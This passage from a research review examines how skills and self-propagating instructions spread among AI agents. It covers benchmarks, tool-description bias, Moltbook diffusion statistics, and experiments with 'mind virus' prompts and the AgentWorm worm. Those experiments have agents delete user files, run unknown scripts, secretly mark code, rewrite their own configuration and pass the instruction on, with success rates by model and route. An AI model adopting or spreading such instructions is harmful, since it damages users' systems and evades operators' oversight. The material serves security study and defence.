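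They compared these scores only with those of the first day. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that improved their own skills without pooling them, so it can't show how much of the gain came from sharing. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. According to the log of nightly decisions, the last rise in search (4.5 points) and the only rise in safety (8 points) came when the system retested its existing skills without adding new ones. The published scores are for the best set of skills found so far, so a lucky result can look like a lasting improvement.

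In a smaller test on three custom requests, one round of revision raised the average score from 30% to 72%. The score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100% once the skill contained the missing procedural details, such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines rose only from 41% to 48%. Pooling skills in a shared file can easily supply a missing fact about the environment, but it helps less with a task that depends on judgment.

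In *SkillSmith*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) later compared SkillClaw with their own system, which revises tools as well as skills. SkillClaw's scores levelled off earlier on the same benchmark. Some faults are easier to repair in the tool. For example, if a program misreads a table, fixing the program avoids the need for a separate workaround in each skill that uses it.

### Whether installed skills help

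Copying a skill helps an agent only if the skill is useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving agents the same tasks with and without human-written skills. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, and a program checks every result. Across 18 combinations of language model and agent software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

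The benefit was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models probably already know more of the procedures. Short, focused skills raised success by about 20 points, but exhaustive documentation hardly helped. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the failures Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate method, replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen on its own, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug.

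These averages probably overstate what a typical skill achieves. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each remaining task came with skills that suited it. An agent that installs a skill from a registry has no guarantee that it will suit the task or improve the result.

The evidence is also mixed on whether skills mainly help weaker models catch up. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) slightly outperformed the stronger GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%), but the weakest model gained the least from skills. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents in 842 environments built from skills, also concludes that skills mostly improve the performance of leading models. A weak model may be unable to follow a procedure even with instructions.

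### Skills that agents write for themselves

In another SkillsBench test, an agent wrote skills for a task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, in all three combinations tested. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.3 points in the benchmark's first version. The benchmark has since changed, so the difference doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that even some tasks in both versions have different instructions, skills or environments.

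Poor writing explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues examined 12 sessions with unusually large differences and found that in 10 of them the agent had never opened or mentioned the new skills. In one Claude Code run, the writing stage used up the session before the agent could deliver an answer. Other skills contained mistakes that the agent followed without question in the second session. One of the few clear successes was misleading because the skill's writer had seen the test environment and listed the exact items that the checking program would look for. Such a skill can get a perfect score and still be useless to an agent with a different task.

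Agents can write much better skills if they keep revising them. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents solved 45.5% of SkillsBench tasks with no skills, 42.9% with skills they had simply written for themselves, 56.4% with human-written skills, and 60.7% with skills that an automatic process had repeatedly improved. Whether a skill has been tested may therefore matter more than who wrote it.

Untested skills also tend to repeat what the model already knows. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had GPT-5.6-Luna write ten skills for each task and then thirty more under the same conditions. Points that appeared in all of the first ten turned up in 95.1% of the later ones, while points missing from the first ten turned up in only 1.1%. A copy of this model therefore has little to gain from installing a skill that another copy wrote without testing. The result also supports the idea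 that agents can have similar skills without having copied them from one another.

### Getting an installed skill read

An agent may have the right skill and never open it. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents 82 SkillsBench tasks with the relevant skills and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. Agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when no others were added. With 1,000 added, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of all runs they opened no skill at all.

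The agents could still recognise most of the relevant skills, picking out 73.9% of them when asked only to choose from the same list of more than 1,000. They struggled when they had to choose while also working on the task. When Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant descriptions with meaningless text of about the same length, the agents recovered most of their performance, so the length of the list was not the main cause of the difficulty. Choosing a handful of skills before starting work also helped.

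The problem was less visible in success rates. The chance of solving a task in three attempts fell only from 51.6% to 38.6%, because strong models often managed without the skill. An operator could therefore easily miss that an agent had stopped using most of its skills. A skill's install count can also stay high while its use falls, because agents have installed many other skills.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made SkillsBench tasks gradually more realistic in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.4% of the tasks when told to load all the right skills, and 51.2% when it could decide for itself what to load. It solved 40.1% when it had to search for the skills among about 34,000 real ones, and 38.4% when the collection didn't include the tailor-made skills, only three points better than with no skills. Two other models did slightly worse in this last test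 than with no skills, perhaps because they wasted effort on unsuitable instructions.

Claude recovered much of the loss by attempting the task and then rewriting the skills it had found. Its success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the tailor-made skills, but rewriting didn't help without them. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that rewriting brings out useful material already there but rarely supplies what is missing.

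Bigger collections of skills don't automatically make agents more capable. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillNet*, built a shared repository of over 600,000 skills and reported 40% higher average rewards and 30% fewer steps in three simulated, text-based environments. But on a separate benchmark they built from real-world skills, agents still had trouble finding skills and combining several of them.

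### Choosing between similar skills

When several skills could do the same job, their wording strongly influences which one an agent picks. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, found that agents chose a reworded version over a functionally equivalent original in 77.6% of trials. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some changes to a tool's description increased its use up to tenfold.

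Such differences could decide whether a skill spreads. If a skill's share of choices rises from 50% to 77.6%, each contact is about 55% more likely to lead to adoption. Other things being equal, its reproduction number would rise from, for example, 0.7 to almost 1.1, so a skill that would have died out could keep spreading even though it works no better. The advantage would shrink if developers of competing skills rewrote their descriptions too.

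Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that praise with no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models, at least as much as a verifiable specification did. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised the smaller model's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%.

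The order of the list can matter even more. When the two descriptions were identical, both models favoured the first tool by about 72 points. In a less controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) likewise finds that models favour particular tools or list positions even when the tools do the same thing. This matters for the skill-copying experiment because Jha and colleagues always listed an agent's peers in the same order, so they couldn't tell whether agents preferred certain peers or certain places in the list.

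Registries could reduce these effects by changing what agents see. In Wang's experiment, the smaller model chose a tool with an adequate limit 49% of the time when the limits appeared in ordinary prose and the worse tool was praised. It did so 88% of the time when the limits were in separate fields and there was no promotional text. Wang also recommends shuffling the list so that no tool benefits from always coming first.

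## Experiments with instructions that make agents pass them on

Even a skill with a persuasive description needs somebody to recommend it, unless the recommendation is part of its text. A self-propagating instruction leads an agent to follow it and pass it on to other agents. Moltbook's skill file came close, but it needed human operators to bring in new members. Several research groups have tested whether agents can keep spreading such instructions by themselves.

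Researchers built the first examples in 2024. Morris II spread through email assistants, Prompt Infection spread between language models that exchanged messages, and Agent Smith spread through a single image. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in both Morris II and Agent Smith a shared memory stored incoming text or images unchanged, so the surrounding system did the copying. Many agents can now edit the files that hold their own standing instructions, so a persuasive message can get the agent to do the copying itself.

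### Six agents on a coding project

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call such ideas and goals "mind viruses". In their first experiment, six agents spent 30 turns each on a software project. Five were ordinary agents that took tasks from a common queue, edited shared files and sent each other messages. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else) gave it a cause and told it to win over the others.

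Two of the causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, were harmless. The other two were one country's dominance over the rest of the world and the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over about nine generations, and kept those that won over the most agents. The results therefore show what carefully selected prompts can do rather than the effect of typical ones.

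Each ordinary agent kept a private file of notes, MEMORY.md. At the end, it received a warning that everything else was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing conservation measures. This test is much stricter than counting mentions, but it still measures what the agent wrote down, not what it would have done next.

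The harmless causes generally spread whichever model the agents used, but DeepSeek V3.2 didn't record AI welfare in its notes, apparently because it had trouble using the file. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. This comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers developed the harmful prompts on Gemini after all their attempts on Haiku had failed, and didn't try to tailor them to Sonnet or GPT-5.4.

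Some agents changed what they worked on. Haiku agents that had adopted the whale cause started writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that had adopted AI supremacy wrote scripts to keep the message in shared files, and often discussed "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent a command to the management address of the cloud server it was running on.

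The cause also spread to far fewer agents when the first agent couldn't message everyone directly. In the fully connected layout it could, but in the layout Papadopoulos and colleagues call "separate", it could reach only one colleague, who could reach the rest. The cause seldom got past that colleague, probably in part because the researchers had developed and selected the prompts in the fully connected layout, where a prompt could score well even if the first agent did all the recruiting.

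### Chains of brief meetings

The second experiment tested whether recruits would recruit others. Two agents, each with its own computer environment, had ten turns each and could exchange messages. The system then wiped the conversation and kept only their files. If the second agent had adopted the instruction, it restarted with its files and met a new agent, and the process repeated.

One of the files, SOUL.md, comes from OpenClaw and describes the agent's character and aims. The agent can edit it, and its contents go into the system prompt every time the agent wakes up. The agent has to open its other files to read them.

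Here, most of the causes from the coding project either died out within a few hops or kept spreading but changed on the way. In later tests with new prompts, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general appeal to treat other minds as real, and one about American dominance became a remark about the computer's operating system. A text can therefore spread very well and still lose its original purpose. Some of the new prompts, however, kept their message largely intact over ten hops, often by telling each agent to copy the text word for word.

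Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried instructions to carry out a specific action. Four of these spread at fairly steady rates on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, mark saved code without telling the user, delete files from the user's home directory, and run an installation script from an unknown source. An instruction to leak secrets had some success on Gemini but failed on Haiku. Some agents adopted the instruction about the script but didn't run the script because they inspected it first, so an agent can pass on an instruction that it hasn't fully carried out.

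Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the instruction in its own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, but it adopted these instructions about as often as Haiku did. A model's resistance to an openly harmful idea therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will resist an instruction that looks like routine maintenance. The successful file-deletion instruction, for instance, presented the deletion as tidying up after a previous user.

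### Why the second hop often fails

An instruction can fail to spread when two agents meet because the carrier never passes it on or because the other agent doesn't adopt it. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the four action instructions.

| Carrier | Instruction spread | Carrier didn't pass it on | Other agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
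| Later agent with the text in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent with the text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Later carriers did worse mainly because they often didn't try to pass the instruction on. When they did try, those with the instruction in SOUL.md succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the first agent. The first agent's SOUL.md contained only the instruction, so it had little else to do. Later carriers usually had OpenClaw's ordinary guidance as well, and the instruction sometimes blended into it. Those that had saved the instruction in another file often overlooked or dismissed it the next time they woke up.

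Agents with an empty SOUL.md and no task adopted and spread the instructions more often than agents with coding work, mostly because the work distracted the latter. One agent carrying a cryptocurrency advertisement decided to keep it, but then noticed an unfinished book-tracking app among its files and asked the other agent about the app instead. A strong personality did not protect agents in the same way. An agent with a pirate persona adopted an instruction and kept talking like a pirate throughout.

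Agents were more suspicious when the researchers told them they were meeting through a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a private imitation of Moltbook and tried to develop posts that would spread there. Some posts got a first agent to adopt the instruction, but none spread to a second. The agents that adopted it wrote their own versions, which took on the philosophical tone of the surrounding posts and obscured the instruction. The researchers also searched posts from the real Moltbook and found several attempts, but no good evidence of a text spreading from agent to agent over many hops.

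Attempts to spread instructions on the imitation site had some success only when they no longer relied on the agent to copy the text. Instead, if an agent ran an installation script, the script replaced the agent's SOUL.md. Posts then passed from one Gemini 3 Flash agent to the next about 60% of the time and between GPT-5.4 agents about 5% of the time, but the method failed on Haiku.

### A worm that can travel in a skill

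*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first published in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, more directly compares ways of carrying the text between agents. The researchers connected unmodified copies of OpenClaw, with default settings, through a simulated group chat and instructed one agent to infect the others. That agent could point another agent to a web page, recommend a skill, or send the full text in a message.

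Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of model, route and action attached to the instruction. The actions were collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources and fetching further orders from a website. A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent wrote the instruction into its own configuration, carried out the attached action after a restart, and then included the instruction in a reply to somebody else.

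| Model | Web page | Skill | Message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super rejected most web pages and messages but accepted nearly every skill. Skills normally contain instructions, and installing one often involves changing settings, so a harmful request stands out less in a skill.

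The skill also travelled furthest, averaging 4.8 hops in chains that Zhang and colleagues stopped after five, compared with 4.1 for the web page and 3.0 for the message. Every agent in a chain receives the same skill file or web page, but each agent rewords a message before passing it on, so over several hops an order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a colleague. An attacker who uses a registry can therefore avoid the copying problem that helped keep posts on the imitation Moltbook from reaching a second agent.

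Some agents blocked the harmful action but still passed the worm on. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the instruction into its configuration in 65% of trials, spread it in 55%, and carried out the harmful action in 48%. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would miss some of the agents that spread the worm. Once the instruction was in the configuration, no agent removed it in any of 90 trials with five restarts each.

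Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separate agent program, where it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills before installing them. It also loads a skill's full text only when a task needs it, so some agents installed the skill without reaching the harmful part.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates in real use than in their experiments. A real group chat has other messages competing for attention, and people who might notice an odd request to change an agent's configuration. In the experiments, the attacking agent could keep talking for eight turns and start again up to three times, which raised DeepSeek's rate from 54% to 78%. The researchers had also prepared the web pages and skill packages in advance.

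They nevertheless project that the worm could settle in at least 95% of a population of 40,000 agents if operators cleaned up 5% of infections per round. This assumes that every agent contacts five others per round and that the laboratory success rates hold throughout. The projection depends heavily on how many others a real OpenClaw agent contacts, which their test didn't measure.

### What a warning can do

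Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one paragraph in SOUL.md stopped the action instructions almost completely. It told agents that some other agents carried "mind viruses", and that any request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the carrier to delete the instruction from its files.

The researchers then tried to develop instructions that would spread despite the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, none had spread beyond one hop. The best reached the first agent about 5% of the time. To keep spreading, a text had to include an open request to be passed on, which was exactly what the warning described.

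Zhang and colleagues got much weaker protection from warnings that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as information, not instructions, lowered it only to 53%. With a further rule against changing configuration files on instructions from messages, web pages or skills, the rate was still 37%, and 50% when the worm spread through skills.

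The two studies used different models and attacks, so the wording of the warnings may explain only part of the gap between their results. But none of the published warnings mentioned the worm's most recognisable feature, the request to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often read the warning and the harmful instruction in the same configuration file, gave them equal weight, and followed the instruction because it was more specific. A warning is probably most useful before the harmful instruction gets into that file. Nobody has yet tested the mind-virus warning against a harmful skill, which is the case that matters most for registries.

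### A limited risk, or one that grows with the population

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the risk as real but currently limited. Effective texts take substantial resources to develop and often fail on other models, and a short warning can stop them. An attacker also often has easier options. On a forum where every agent can see every post, publishing the same message many times is simpler than persuading other agents to repeat it. A self-propagating text is more useful inside a company, where an outsider may be able to reach only one agent and the agent with valuable permissions is several steps away.

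The researchers say this could change mainly because an agent creates a variant every time it rewrites an instruction, and the variants that spread best leave the most copies. A large population would therefore do for free the kind of search that the researchers paid for. They tested this by running the four action instructions through 20 hops. Some of the surviving versions of the cryptocurrency advertisement and the installation instruction then spread better than the originals. Agents had softened commands, added a named agent's endorsement, or attached a growing list of earlier carriers. The test had only 50 meetings per version, so luck may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also wiped every file except SOUL.md between hops, so variants could survive only there.

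Selection favours text that agents are willing to repeat, so it doesn't necessarily make a text more harmful. The political messages that turned into vague appeals had become easier to accept. But the instruction to delete files stayed mostly unchanged over 20 hops, so copying can also preserve harmful text.

A feature can be common in successful texts without having been selected for. The evolved texts often used a strange style, with talk of resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes", but Kimi K2.5 wrote this way before any selection. Of its first attempts, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the successful texts. Removing the style tended to weaken texts promoting harmful causes but made less difference to those promoting harmless ones. A filter that looked for this language would catch many of these laboratory examples but could miss a plainly worded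 text.

Developers are also making models more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for text that can take control of a model. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against this attacker and says the model became much more robust.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested agents that read and wrote documents for simulated users, who shared the documents among themselves. The agents never messaged one another. In groups of up to 12 agents, one harmful document passed its message to 38% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30, with three such documents, the message reached 60–80% of the Luna agents, and some chains of transmission were eight hops long. Finding a text that worked on Luna took 4,002 development runs, so resistance may make an attack harder without ruling it out.

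In that attack, agents also sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the harmful text. Blocking connections to unknown servers would prevent this, and the text would then degrade as agents paraphrased it. The argument that the risk is limited is therefore stronger when agents have to reproduce a text themselves than when a server, script or skill file copies it for them.

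### What a planted first case leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers created the first carrier or harmful document themselves. They could then measure how often a contact led to adoption, but they also set the number of contacts. The 20-hop test, for example, had 20 meetings at every hop, even if only a few agents had adopted the instruction at the previous hop.

Suppose a carrier passes the instruction on in half of its meetings. If each carrier meets only one new agent before its operator resets it, the reproduction number is 0.5, and the chance of a single chain reaching 20 hops is about one in a million. If each carrier meets ten new agents, the reproduction number is 5, and the instruction could spread quickly. The test would give the same result in both cases. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know how often real agents meet and how soon operators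 notice the instruction.

A planted case also can't show how often such instructions arise without a researcher to write them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a little evidence from OpenAI, which found texts that copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages during the adversarial training of its models, but saw no effects outside simulated tools. Because adversarial training deliberately exposes models to attacks, this doesn't show how often agents would produce such texts in ordinary work.

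## Measurements of how mentions of tools spread on Moltbook

Researchers can watch tools become popular on Moltbook without introducing the tools themselves, because every post is public and timestamped. But posts record only mentions, and it is hard to tell what a rise in mentions means.

### Forty-seven capabilities in twelve days

In March 2026, Zerhoudi and colleagues used keywords to follow 47 "capabilities" through 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. Of these, 29 were benign, such as GitHub and Python. Another 11, including trading and automation, were dual-use, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends. The other 7 were risky, such as exploits and prompt injection (text that tricks an agent into ignoring its instructions). Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. The estimated reproduction numbers were 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for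 risky ones.

These figures describe awareness. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a post can't show whether an agent can use what it mentions. A keyword search also counts a warning about an exploit the same as an offer to share one.

Of the 18,350 agents that mentioned at least one of the 47 capabilities, 71.7% mentioned a dual-use one. Putting this share, f, into the SIS formula 1/(1 − f) gives a reproduction number of 3.53. The formula gives a value above 1 if even one agent mentions a capability, so Zerhoudi and colleagues regard only the size of the number as informative. But f includes every agent that had ever mentioned a capability, so the SIR relation suits it better, and it gives reproduction numbers of about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1 from the same data.

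The differences between the groups are also hard to interpret, because f includes every agent that mentioned at least one capability in the group. Suppose that 20% of agents mention each of three tools, independently. Each tool alone would have an R0 of 1.25, but the three together would have an R0 of 1.95, even though none of them had spread faster. The high figure for dual-use capabilities may mean only that agents often talk about automation.

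The result also depends on which agents are counted. The main estimate excludes agents that mentioned none of these capabilities, but those that read about them were exposed without adopting, so they belong in the total. When Zerhoudi and colleagues counted all 46,872 agents, the estimates fell to between 1.09 and 1.39.

### A new site filling up

The doubling times don't support the ranking of the groups either. Since they were nearly equal, R0 should also be nearly equal unless the groups had different generation intervals (the time between one agent's mention and the mentions it causes). For example, with an interval of 12 hours, the basic SIR formula gives an R0 of 1.6 to 1.7 for every group. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that their two methods agree if the intervals are between 5 and 39 hours, but they did not measure the intervals. For the methods to agree, the risky group would need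 the shortest interval and the dual-use group the longest. It is hard to see why agents would pass on mentions of exploits about eight times as fast as mentions of trading.

Moltbook itself was also growing quickly. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it went from a single post on 27 January to 38,732 posts on 31 January, which is about 15 doublings in four days, or one roughly every six hours. If a constant share of posts mentions Python, mentions of Python double as fast as posts do, even if no agent takes the idea from another.

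In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the site for eight months and describe this early growth as a launch transient. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that. A doubling time from the first 12 days therefore can't predict how quickly a new tool would become known on the site later in the year.

Zerhoudi and colleagues have better evidence of spread from a test that needs neither formula. They shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times, keeping fixed which agent had posted in which community. If agents pick up mentions from one another, the real mentions should cluster in time more than the shuffled ones. This was true for both dual-use capabilities (p < 0.001) and benign ones (p = 0.005).

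For risky capabilities, the test found no sign of spread (p = 0.993). If the test was one-sided, as the other results suggest, almost all the shuffled versions were at least as bunched as the real data. The timing of the posts therefore doesn't support the published R0 of 1.26 for this group.

The test makes pure chance an unlikely explanation for the first two groups, but it can't distinguish copying from a shared cause or from agents posting in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose removing posts and tracking the effects, which would be a much stronger test.

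### Whether the spread resists suppression

Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that mentions would keep spreading even if a platform greatly reduced their transmission. They report that a 30% reduction still leaves dual-use capabilities with an R0 of 2.01. In their most extreme scenario, transmission falls by 70% and communities drop topics sooner, but R0 stays above 1 in every group.

These results don't follow from the stated rule. If transmission falls by a share X, the new reproduction number should be R0 × (1 − X). A 30% cut should therefore reduce 3.53 to 2.47, not 2.01. A 70% cut should take two of the groups well below 1, even before accounting for communities dropping topics sooner.

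| Group | f | Published R0 | R0 from the SIR relation | Published R0 × 0.3 | Published result of the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 71.7% | 3.53 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 57.1% | 2.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 20.6% | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

The published figures fit a calculation that applies the cut to f instead. For dual-use capabilities, 70% of 0.717 is 0.502, and 1/(1 − 0.502) is 2.01. Multiplying f by 0.15 reproduces all three results of the extreme scenario. A 70% cut followed by a halving gives this factor of 0.15, and the halving may represent the faster loss of interest.

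Reducing f can't bring the value of this formula below 1, so the apparent resistance to suppression comes from the formula. Even a 99% cut would leave dual-use capabilities at 1.007.

This is a recalculation from the published figures, not a result that Zerhoudi and colleagues report. Under their stated rule, only dual-use capabilities would stay above 1 after a 70% cut, and that group would also fall below 1 if communities dropped the topic about 6% sooner. With the SIR values as the starting point, a 44% cut would bring all three groups below 1. These calculations don't prove that moderation would work, because the starting values are doubtful.

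### Phrases that pass from post to post

Yee and Koh, also writing in March 2026, looked for repeated phrases instead of named tools. Their data cover 90,704 agents between 28 January and 20 February. They define a cascade as a set of posts that contain the same sequence of two to five words and come from at least two agents, and treat the earliest post as the source.

Yee and Koh found 10,323 cascades and classed 317 of them as skill cascades. This label depends on the community where the first post appeared, so the 317 are phrases that started in particular communities, and agents did not necessarily adopt them as skills. The share of skill cascades (3%) also means little, because the paper reports exactly 10,000 cascades of ordinary text, which looks more like a limit in the program than a natural total.

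A two-word phrase can easily appear in two posts by chance. The minimum of two agents is also easy to meet. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a spam campaign in which two accounts posted the same slogan 5,295 times on 31 January, including 4,999 times in a single minute. The slogan meets the definition of a cascade, even though the security company 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts.

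Yee and Koh count 8.59 million "adoption events" in 2.73 million interactions. There are more events than interactions because one post can contain phrases from several cascades. The events average 832 per cascade, but the fitted distribution of cascade sizes implies an average size of only about 290, even among the larger cascades. Cascade size and the number of adoption events must therefore measure different things, perhaps because the events include repeats by the same agent.

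Cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, although the fit covers only cascades larger than 104. In that range, cascades of at least ten times a given size are about 37 times rarer than cascades of at least that size. A few phrases therefore account for much of the repetition. Word frequencies in ordinary text are also very uneven, so this doesn't show that the phrases were contagious. The exact form of the distribution is also uncertain, because the power law fits only slightly better than a lognormal distribution and no better than a power law with a cut-off.

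When Yee and Koh grouped agents by their replies and mentions, 93.5% fell into a low-activity periphery. Most of the visible recommendations must therefore come from a small minority of agents.

### Whether repetition helps

Yee and Koh also estimated how the chance of using a phrase changes with the number of exposures, E. In their model, the logarithm of the odds is −4.88 + 0.328E − 0.0074E², which gives the following probabilities.

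| Exposures | Chance of using the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 22 | 22.3% |
| 40 | 2.7% |

If the model holds at zero exposures, an agent that has never seen a phrase is almost three-quarters as likely to use it as an agent that has seen it once. In that case, many apparent adoptions would be agents independently using common wording.

Yee and Koh describe the pattern as saturating contagion because the E² term is negative. But that term acts on the logarithm of the odds, not on the probability. The probability rises by about half a percentage point per exposure between the first and fifth exposures, and by more than one point per exposure between the fifth and tenth. It starts to level off only after about 13 exposures. At low counts, the curve therefore looks more like complex contagion, in which repeated exposures become more effective. The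 fall after 22 exposures may result only from the choice of equation, since a curve of this form must eventually turn down.

A second model gives the opposite result. Its hazard ratio of 0.53 means that each further exposure goes with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. An agent with ten exposures would then adopt at 0.3% of the rate of an agent with one. In the first model, the agent with ten exposures is more than eight times as likely to adopt as the agent with one. Saturation can't explain the difference, because it would weaken the positive effect of further exposures without making it negative.

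The two models may not describe comparable data. The second used a sample of 100 cascades, in which 43% of observations ended in adoption, while the first model's probability never exceeds about 22%. Selection could also produce a low hazard ratio, because agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, so those that have seen it ten times without using it include many that never will.

Timing may also matter. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The discussion may be nearly over by an agent's tenth exposure. The second model can account for a decline that all cascades share, but not for topics that fade at different speeds.

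Research on human social media suggests two more explanations. *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (2014) reports that an exposure to a hashtag has much less effect on people who receive many posts. If the same is true of agents, those that read the most would collect many exposures with little effect. *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013) finds that each exposure does raise the chance of a response, after accounting for whether people were likely to see the message. The Moltbook archive records what agents write but not what they read, so Yee and Koh could count only possible exposures. Their data can't show whether repeating a phrase makes agents more likely to use it.

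### Why shared wording is weak evidence of copying

Agents in a community can come to sound alike even if none of them changes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar in meaning 377,018 posts were across 18 weeks in 42 Moltbook communities. Similarity rose significantly in 12 communities and fell significantly in eight.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with agents that had been active in at least ten of the 18 weeks, because if agents were learning from one another, those that stayed longest should have grown most alike. These agents did not converge significantly in any of the communities that had become more uniform overall.

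A better explanation is that agents tend to join communities they already resemble. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community they joined, compared with 0.34 to a randomly chosen one. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks rather than 3.4). A community can therefore fill up with agents that already talk about the same tools. The agents' standing instructions may explain much of this sorting, but Li and colleagues couldn't see them.

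*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also finds little change in individual agents. After receiving votes and comments, agents wrote new posts that were on average no more similar to their successful earlier posts than to their unsuccessful ones. This result covers only what agents write, and an agent that doesn't adjust its posts to feedback could still install a skill it has read about.

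The instruction file that agents regularly fetch from Moltbook can also change the behaviour of thousands of them at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used archived copies to compare behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion from the largest community, such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day.

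The second drop overstates the effect of the ban, because posts on other topics were declining too. Cryptocurrency's share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Still, a central file can change what many agents do without the agents learning from each other. If the file recommended a tool, mentions of that tool could rise as steeply as in an epidemic.

Several of these changes happened during the periods that the two spread studies cover. On 5 February, for example, the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. That gave them more chances to post and to see each other's posts, so it could have increased both independent mentions and copying.

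Even a shared arbitrary detail, such as a misspelled command, would show only that an agent had copied some text, perhaps to criticise it.

### What agents teach each other

Posts that explain how to do something pass on a skill more directly than repeated phrases do. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,755 of 28,683 posts (6%) as procedural, using title words such as "skill", "tutorial" and "setup". In the same group's larger sample of 231,080 posts, the share was 15–18%. The keyword list had changed and now included the common word "how", so the higher share doesn't show that agents had started to teach more.

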